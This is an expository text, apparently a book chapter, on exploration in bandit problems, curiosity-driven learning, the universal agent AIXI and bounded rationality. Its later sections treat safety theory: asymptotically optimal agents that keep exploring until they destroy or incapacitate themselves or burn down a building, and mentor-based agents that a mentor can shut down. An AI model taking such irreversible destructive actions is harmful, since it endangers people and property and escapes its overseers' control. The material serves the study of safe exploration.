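Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent that chooses optimally never learns which option is best. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, so each possible price is like a slot machine. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the truth. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*,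 proved a general version for independent machines, constant discounting and a finite number of possible types of machine. Whenever an optimal policy selects a machine, there is a positive probability that this machine will remain an optimal choice forever, so the agent may never discover a better one.

Harrison and colleagues show how an agent can stop learning even while it still sees results. Suppose a customer buys at price p with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1 both formulas give 0.5, so whether the customer buys at that price is no evidence for either. A seller who thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first, and who maximises only the next sale's expected revenue, will charge exactly 1. He will learn nothing and charge 1 again, earning 6% or 8% less than he could if he knew which formula was true. Harrison and colleagues found two modified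 versions of this short-sighted policy whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

Unlike the short-sighted seller, who ignores the value of learning, Rothschild's seller accounts for it correctly but may still stop experimenting because of discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that incomplete learning under the Gittins rule is often described without mentioning that it depends on discounting, although Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the rule learns completely.

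### Low regret in every environment

The calculations so far average over the prior, so they can accept a bad result in some environments for the sake of better results in others. Herbert Robbins proposed a different standard in 1952, as *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recounts. It fixes the true qualities of the machines and measures regret, which is the shortfall compared with playing the best machine every time. If p* is the best machine's probability of winning, the regret after T pulls is

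T · p* − the expected number of wins

By this standard, a good rule's regret grows much more slowly than T, whatever the machines are like. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 fails this standard because, when the unknown machine wins 90% of the time, the agent's regret is at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per pull, or about 300 wins in 10,000 pulls.

Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a rule which does well in every environment must keep checking the machines that look worse. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) presents their result as a lower bound on how often the agent plays an inferior machine. For a machine that wins with probability p, the number of plays must grow at least as fast as

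ln T / D, where D = p · ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

D measures how quickly playing the inferior machine reveals that it is worse than the best one. If the unknown machine wins half the time and the safe one 60%, D is about 0.02, and the formula gives about 450 plays of the unknown machine out of 10,000, for a regret of 45. If it wins only 30% of the time, 50 plays are enough. The logarithm appears because the loss from wrongly abandoning a machine is proportional to T, so the chance of doing so must be around 1/T. The chance of being misled falls exponentially with the number of plays, so reducing it to 1/T takes a number of plays proportional to ln T.

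Two well-known algorithms achieve regret of this order. The upper confidence bound rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 under the name UCB1, works as follows:

1. Play every machine once.
2. Before pull t, give each machine the score m + √(2 ln t / n), where m is its average payout so far and n is how often the agent has played it.
3. Play the machine with the highest score, update its average and repeat from step 2.

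The second part of the score is a bonus for uncertainty. For a given n, the chance that a machine is really better than its score is at most 1/t⁴. A machine can therefore score high because it is good, which makes it worth playing, or because the agent knows little about it, which makes playing it informative. A machine's bonus keeps growing while it goes unplayed, so the agent never abandons it for good. Suppose the agent uses this rule for the unknown machine and scores the safe one at 0.6. If the unknown machine loses every time, the agent will play it 16 times before first trying the safe one. After 50 losses and no wins, it will not return to the unknown machine until about pull 8,100.

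Thompson sampling is older. William Thompson proposed it in 1933:

1. For each machine, draw a random number from the agent's current probability distribution for that machine's quality.
2. Play the machine with the highest number.
3. Update that machine's distribution by Bayes' rule and repeat.

The agent thus plays each machine with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best. After one loss, the agent plays the unknown machine again with a probability of 16%. After four losses and no wins, the probability is 1%. It never reaches zero, so the agent can recover from an unlucky start.

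The bonus has to grow with the number of pulls. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, considered agents that choose by any score within a confidence interval of fixed reliability. They proved that, with some constant probability, such agents play the better of two machines hardly at all, so their regret grows in proportion to T. Making the intervals wider reduces this probability exponentially, but it only becomes negligible when the width grows with ln T, as it does in UCB1. (All these results assume that no pull can destroy the agent, which a machine built for unknown worlds cannot take for granted.)

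### Which standard suits which purpose

Villar and colleagues compared the rules in 10,000 simulated trials of 148 patients each. One treatment worked for 30% of patients and the other for 50%. Power is the chance that a trial detects the difference.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Average number of successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
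| Upper confidence bound | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74 successes. The Gittins rule came closest, but it gave the worse treatment to only 19 patients on average, too few for most trials to show which treatment was better. The version of Thompson sampling in this comparison starts out close to equal randomisation, so the ordinary version would probably explore less.

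The discounted standard suits an agent whose designer trusts the prior and whose later rewards count for less, perhaps because the game may end at any time. It also suits short problems. With four pulls, UCB1 would play the unknown machine every time and earn 2.00 on average, against 2.43 for the best policy. Low regret is a better aim when the agent will make the same choice thousands of times, the last choice matters as much as the first, and nobody can defend a particular prior. If other people will rely on a trial's finding after it ends, equal randomisation may be best, because most of the benefit comes from reaching the right conclusion.

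Discounting causes much of the difference between the two standards. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy* proves regret guarantees for an undiscounted Gittins rule over a fixed number of pulls, and extends them to the exact Bayesian policy when there are two machines. However, *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) notes that the finite-horizon index takes far more computation than a simple confidence-bound rule.

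### Many agents with a few pulls each

Sometimes agents play the same machines in turn, and each sees the earlier agents' results but cares only about its own. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies this situation, with examples such as shoppers who read reviews and people who share their experiences of using an AI system. An agent that chooses only once has no reason to explore. The paper examines whether giving each agent a few choices would lead to enough exploration, since agents would then explore for their own benefit and their discoveries would accumulate.

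The two machines from the example show why this may fail. Agents with three pulls each never try the unknown machine. An agent with four to 13 pulls tries it, but half the time the first pull loses and the agent gives up. The next agent sees that loss. Even if a second pull revealed the machine's exact quality, the expected gain over 12 further pulls would not make up for the expected loss on that pull, so this agent stays with the safe machine too, and so does everyone after it. A single agent with all the pulls would have kept trying the unknown machine. According to Villar and colleagues' tables, it is still worth another try after one loss when 40 pulls are left.

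Banihashem and colleagues prove that this is typical when both machines are of unknown quality. In their model, each agent has the same fixed number of pulls, correct prior beliefs and the full record. Agents may skip pulls and pay a small cost for each one they make. For any fixed number of pulls per agent, there is a positive probability that the better machine gets only a few plays in total, so the group's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. The proof uses a run of early losses so bad that the machine would look unattractive even to an agent who imagined winning on every one of its own pulls. The result holds whether agents care about the sum of their payouts, the best one or the worst one, but it depends on the payouts being random. If each machine always paid a fixed amount and agents with two pulls cared only about the better payout, the first agent would try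 both machines and everyone would then know which was better.

The minimum probability of failure that the theorem guarantees shrinks quickly as episodes get longer, so it is little guide to how often agents with long episodes would fail. The theorem does show that a platform cannot count on its users to explore enough. Adding optimistic agents may be one remedy, since the 2023 paper found that a small share of them can greatly reduce the group's regret.

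### Curiosity and the noisy television

In all these problems the agent explores only to gain later reward. Designers can also reward exploration directly by adding an intrinsic reward to the ordinary one. The agent then receives r + β · b at each step, where r is the ordinary reward, b is a bonus for meeting something new or surprising, and β sets the bonus's weight. Designers do this because in a large environment nobody can calculate the value of information exactly, and the ordinary reward may come so rarely that an agent acting at random never finds it.

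In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early bonus based on the agent's own prediction error. The agent learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and it earns more where its predictions are worse. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this bonus as the only reward in 54 simulated environments. The best version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and one agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put rewards where players will find something new. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the end, an agent without the bonus never reached the goal, while agents with the bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

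When the maze contained a television and the agent had an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This happened because experience removes the prediction error that comes from ignorance but not the error that comes from chance. With 16 equally likely channels, every press gives 4 bits of surprise, even to an agent that understands the television perfectly. Elsewhere in the maze the bonus runs out as the agent learns, so the television eventually offers the largest bonus. Yet the value of information there is zero, because seeing the next channel would not change what the agent should do.

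The problem predates 2018. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged soon after the first proposal, and in the same year Schmidhuber suggested fixing it by rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried another remedy. Their agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network for the current observation, and receives its prediction error as a bonus. The same observation always produces the same output, so the error should disappear for anything the agent has seen often enough. With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, without seeing any human play. But a screen that never shows the same picture twice can still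 look new to the agent, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that the method's performance fell sharply in one of the paper's noisier tests.

Hou, An and Du returned to rewarding progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the old error minus the new one. In front of a noisy television, the two errors are equal on average, so the bonus is about zero from the start. In a test with a simulated car, adding a source of noise reduced the share of possible states that their agent visited from 77% to 67%. For an agent using one of the prediction-error bonuses from the 2018 study, the share fell from 91% to 13%. Without noise, though, four of the six rival methods explored more than the progress-based one.

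Even steady progress in prediction is not useful if what the agent is learning to predict will never affect its decisions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) therefore treats curiosity bonuses as rough signals of the value of information, and argues that they fail when they don't match that value. It proposes bonuses based on changes in a score that depends on what the agent has experienced. Gains and losses in the score cancel out over time, so the agent cannot keep accumulating bonuses by watching the television forever, and the bonus does not change which final behaviour is best.

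*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) applies this history to agents built on language models. It argues that such agents try varied actions but are not curious, because the model's weights stay fixed while it works. In the paper's view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions for what it can learn from them, and keep what it learns after the text in its context is gone. An agent studying a new material, for example, would run the experiment that best separates its competing hypotheses instead of testing them in any order.

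This is a reasonable way to define curiosity, but an agent with fixed weights may still explore well. The Gittins rule is also a fixed function from histories to actions, and only the record of wins and losses changes during play. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a language model can do something similar with the text it has read so far, and bandit tests of such models can help answer that question.

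## An agent built for every computable world

The agents in the earlier cases started out knowing a good deal, such as how reliable their hearing was or that no pull of a slot machine could end the game. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent whose designer knows only that some computer program could generate its world. He introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it in a 2005 book. The agent, now called AIXI, averages over possible environments as Russell and Subramanian's formula V(f) does, but its prior favours short programs and does not depend on the designer's knowledge of the task.

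### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action at step k as

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the present step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the observation that follows it and rₖ is the reward. The observation and reward together make up the percept.
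- q is a program that might be generating the world.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of percepts that q produces in response to those actions.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

The maximisations and sums alternate because the agent chooses an action, the world responds, and the agent chooses again. The agent learns because programs that would have produced a different past drop out of W. Random worlds need no special treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

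Suppose the agent is on its last step and only three programs still fit its history, with lengths of 5, 7 and 8 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. The shortest program gives a reward of 0.4 for the left button and nothing for the right. The other two give a reward of 1 for the right button and nothing for the left. The expected reward is 8 × 0.4 / 11 ≈ 0.29 for the left button and 3/11 ≈ 0.27 for the right, so the agent presses left. If any earlier percept had contradicted the shortest program, the agent would press right.

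According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by definition.

### Why no computer can run it

To calculate W, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history. Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimates will approach the right values, but it cannot tell how close they are. Programmers have built rough approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker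 and Pacman without being given the rules. (The mail-sorting case considers how an agent should act when its computing time is limited.)

Programs that stop producing output also make the agent's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, or ignorance about what comes next.

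In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the world falls silent before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1. If silence means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should prefer action 1. If silence instead means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation it considers possible. The lowest reward in this world is 1, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it.

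Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value if no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent whose rewards are all negative would seek death, since death's reward of zero would be an improvement.

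Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI can maximise many measures other than total reward, but some measures have no best policy. Suppose the only source of reward is a button that gives 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and later rewards count in full. Never pressing the button earns nothing, but whenever the agent presses it, waiting one more step would have earned more. They rule out such cases by requiring that events in the distant future make little difference to the measure.

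AIXI is also separate from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and percepts. Since no program can compute AIXI, none of the programs it considers contains an exact copy of it. AIXI can therefore represent its own destruction only through its percepts, for example as silence or as zero reward forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses how AIXI fails when the agent is part of its environment, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, sets out to define this failure mathematically.

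### A belief the agent never tests

AIXI's designer still has to choose the universal computer U. This choice sets the prior, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. The choice matters little for pure prediction, since changing U adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent's actions determine what evidence it gets.

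Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by repeating one action, and rewards range from 0 to 1. It assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that any new action brings 0 forever, and 1% to the hypothesis that it brings 1 forever. Trying something new has an expected value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step, so the agent keeps repeating the old action. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for that action, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities are still 99% and 1% after a million steps. If new actions really bring 1, the agent earns half of what it could forever, although a single trial would have revealed its mistake.

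This agent could learn from one percept, unlike the dung beetle, whose prior rules out a lost ball, though it has no reason to seek that percept. Patience made the agent at the slot machines explore more, but it doesn't help here, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain. If a failed trial lost the agent only one step's reward, after which it could return to earning 0.5, the trial would be worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5γ per step on average. That is more than 0.5 when the discount factor γ is above about 0.99.

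Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind dogmatic, and they prove that one exists for any policy π that a computer can follow. Let ξ be the mixture of environments under an ordinary universal prior:

1. Construct a world ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays zero forever once it departs from π.
2. Form a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. This still counts as a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.
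3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so its experience never changes their relative weights.
4. Departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π for as long as ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε.

The policy can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π might get only every third bit right, so AIXI would average a third, less than an agent that guessed at random. An agent that looked only one step ahead would not be stuck with π, because no later punishment could deter it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

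The same construction affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitably chosen computer.

Leike and Hutter consider the computers that produce such priors unnatural, but a test that excludes them is hard to find. A designer could accept only computers that need a short translator to run ordinary programs, but with ε at 0.001, the dogmatic computer needs a translator of just 10 bits. A translator in the other direction has to describe π, but that description is short if π is a simple bad policy. Both lengths also depend on which computer counts as ordinary, and the designer still has to choose that computer.

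An agent may also stop exploring under a milder prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving one from the start, and spreads the rest over later steps. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is better than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 99%. The expected value of another attempt is then at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even though the action might start giving rewards on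 the next step.

### Why Pareto optimality excludes nothing

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the choice of prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

Suppose a rival policy does better than policy π in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some program reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment. The argument works even if π is to do nothing. Any given habit is rewarded in some environment in the class, so comparing agents across the whole class cannot eliminate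 any of them without a prior.

### Doing well in the end

Another standard requires an agent to learn to act well in whichever environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two versions. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V^π(h) be the reward that the agent's own policy π can expect. In every computable environment, the agent must satisfy

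V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows

The strong version requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails both. For example, if new actions give a reward of 1, the agent that never tries one has a gap of 0.5 forever.

According to Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that meets this standard, provided that rewards beyond some fixed horizon count for almost nothing. The agent explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, so the earlier result does not apply to it.

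Thompson sampling also works here if the agent draws a whole environment from its beliefs, instead of a quality for each slot machine, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is best for the true environment. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible shrinks to zero.

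This method would free the agent from its dogmatic belief but expose it to a large risk. Each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the hypothesis that new actions bring a reward of 1, so after 69 draws the agent is more likely than not to have tried a new action. The agent itself estimates a 99% chance that it will then earn zero forever.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling its environment. It chooses the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that its gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance ε if its class of predictors includes one that is correct for the agent's own behaviour. In the proof, the agent acts at random on a fixed share of steps, at most ε(1 − γ)/10. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is up to one step in 1,000. The guarantee therefore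 allows the agent to keep trying untested actions for as long as it runs, however dangerous they may be.

### Heaven and hell

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so it does not count irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent must first press one of two unlabeled buttons. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and the other to hell, where it is 0 forever. No later action can change the reward, so after the first press every policy is equally good, and an agent in hell is asymptotically optimal.

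Regret counts losses from the start, so an agent in hell adds 1 to its regret at every step. No agent can guarantee low regret in both this world and its mirror image, because it has the same information in each before its first press. Leike and colleagues therefore prove low regret for Thompson sampling only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

A prior would determine which button the agent chooses, but the choice could be wrong. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives 99.9% of its weight to one version of this world. Under this prior, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 on Legg and Hutter's measure, depending only on its first action.

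### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploration can be fatal even if no single step is as risky as the first press in that world. They consider any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They assume that the agent's true environment contains no heaven, meaning the value of the agent's future rewards never approaches the maximum. Then, with probability 1, any event the agent could cause will either happen or become inaccessible.

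An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed, computable course of action would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen, because anyone who can use ordinary objects freely can also use them for self-harm.

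The proof has two stages:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only five times in a situation that keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the sixth attempt, and then pays the maximum forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it would behave the same way in the second and never reach the maximum reward. It would then not be asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies to any other number, so the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often.
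2. If destruction remains accessible, one of those courses of action causes it with at least some fixed probability. At 1% per attempt, the chance of surviving 460 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, in which opportunities for the event may continue but must become rare. They add that known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even in worlds that contain a heaven.

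The theorem gives no date, so an agent might work for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as a chess program that has no way to destroy itself, which we would not ordinarily call incapacitated. Engineers can satisfy the theorem without harming the agent by removing every means of destruction from a laboratory, but that is much harder in the open world. The theorem also applies to events other than the agent's destruction. An agent that repeatedly had the chance to burn down the building would eventually do so, unless it lost the ability.

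This outcome follows from requiring the agent to do well in every computable world, including worlds where the sixth leap from a roof brings endless reward. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not rule it out. They consider it reasonable that AIXI may likewise decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. But whether AIXI stops exploring at the right point depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can stop it before it has tried anything.

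### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over the choice.

They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If Mentee kept handing over at a steady rate, it would expect to learn an infinite amount in total, which is impossible because its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what following the mentor would earn, so it would notice if it were doing worse and change its behaviour.

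They tested an approximate version in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Agents could earn rewards at dispensers, but an agent that entered a hidden trap scored −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. The three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Because the mentor knew every trap, the test doesn't show how Mentee would do with a mentor who knew only some of them.

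The theorem does not apply to Mentee, because Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor's performance. A mentor who always repeated the action worth 0.5 would teach it nothing about new actions. Mentee may also destroy itself when it is not exploring, if it wrongly predicts that an untested action is good.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) deals with catastrophic events more directly, using an agent that yields to a mentor the first time a catastrophic event of a simple, describable kind occurs. The mentor can then shut the agent down. The designer can make the agent more cautious by changing one parameter. However, the agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it loses some harmless options. The safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause a catastrophe themselves, even when they take over after another policy has acted. A mentor may be unable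 to stop a successor that the agent has already created.

### Asking before a risky step

Both Mentee and AIXI hold beliefs about every computable world, which no real machine could do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that needs only a set of policies its mentor might be following and a way to measure how similar two situations are. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps, calculated as the product of the probabilities at each step. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

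This standard is much stricter than the one for slot machines, which allowed an agent to make many mistakes as long as its average loss shrank. Suppose each wrong action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent errs on half of 10,000 steps. The average risk is only one in 2,000 per step, but the agent has less than a 1% chance (0.999^5000) of surviving all the steps.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in some cases. This means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the safe actions in the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there.

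They then make two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, the following method works:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight. At random moments, ask the mentor what to do, and reduce the weight of the policies that would have chosen differently.
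2. At other times, draw a policy at random according to the weights and consider the action it recommends.
3. If the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation, take it. Otherwise, ask.

The first step keeps mistakes rare, and the third limits the damage from each one. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of time steps on which the agent asks fall to zero.

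The share may fall very slowly. When n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions if one number is enough and 720,000 if it takes ten. With ten numbers, the run would have to be about four trillion times longer to halve the share. These are upper limits, so the method may ask less often in practice. But they do not guarantee that it will soon need little supervision on a complicated task.

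The 2024 model also simplifies the problem, since catastrophe is the only lasting effect that counts against the agent and survival is its only goal. Plaut and colleagues posed the fuller problem as an open question, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answered in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent seeks reward in a world where some steps are irreversible, with no reset after a mistake. Under similar assumptions, both its total regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps.

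In the heaven-and-hell world, an agent that followed the 2024 method would ask its mentor before its first press, because it would have no earlier situation to compare with this one. If the mentor knew which button led to heaven, one question would be enough. If the mentor didn't know, the agent would do no better than guessing, but its regret would still be zero, because the method measures regret against the mentor.

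## A mail-sorting machine that must decide in time

No computer can run AIXI, but even in a small world the definition of a rational agent leaves out the time it takes to choose. It assumes that the agent can find the best action the instant a percept arrives, but a real agent's surroundings keep changing while it calculates. According to an essay on the website Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

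### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that an agent might meet:

- Perfect rationality: at every instant, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, given its percepts so far.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been rational when it started to deliberate.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of computations and action, allowing for the time the computations take.
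- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best among those its machine can run.

Chess under tournament rules shows how these four kinds of rationality differ. A perfectly rational player would make its best move immediately. A calculatively rational program would find the same move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time. A metalevel rational program would search only the positions that led it to the best choice before its time ran out. Working out which positions those are is often harder than choosing a move, and it takes time from the same clock. A bounded-optimal program is one that wins the most points on average, however it chooses its moves.

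The first and last standards have similar formulas. V(f) is again the average score of an agent function f. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = arg max_f V(f)

where "arg max" means the f with the highest value. This formula does not mention a machine, whereas bounded optimality starts from a machine M and the set L_M of programs that M can run:

l_opt = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(Agent(l, M))

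Since L_M is finite, at least one program in it must have the highest score. For example, the number of different programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits, and at least one of them must play chess at least as well, on average, as any other.

Russell and Subramanian choose among programs because programs are what designers control. Programs generate actions and computations, and there may be no program that can produce the best action or the best computation. A program also has to work in many situations. If it faced only one known chess position, the best program would print the best move without searching. Searching is worthwhile only because the program must also handle positions its designer did not foresee.

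*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) draws a parallel with a learning system that can represent only some of the possible prediction rules. The best rule it can represent may be wrong where an ideal predictor would be right, but no other rule available to it does better on average.

### Reading a letter before the next one arrives

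Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and drops it into a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the current one. In their model, a signal announces the next letter, and the machine then sorts the current letter using the best reading it has finished, or sends it to a reject bin. The machine has several readers, each with a running time and a quality, its chance of reading the postcode correctly. A program is a fixed sequence of readers.

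If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the best program is the single most accurate reader that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but the score drops by c points each second, the best program is the single reader with the highest quality minus c times its running time. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of readers may do better than any single one.

Suppose a quick reader takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, and a careful one takes 2 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 4 seconds. A correct reading scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The middle columns show the expected score for each second in which the next letter might arrive.

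| Program | 0–1 s | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful alone | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Quick alone | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.525 |
| Quick, then careful | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.575 |

Running the quick reader first delays the careful one by a second, but it gives the machine a usable answer in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile only if the quick reader is right more than 45% of the time.

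Russell and Subramanian build the best sequence from a simple fact. If a reader of quality q finishes at time t, and the best earlier reader has quality q′, the new reader adds

(q − q′) · (1 − P(t))

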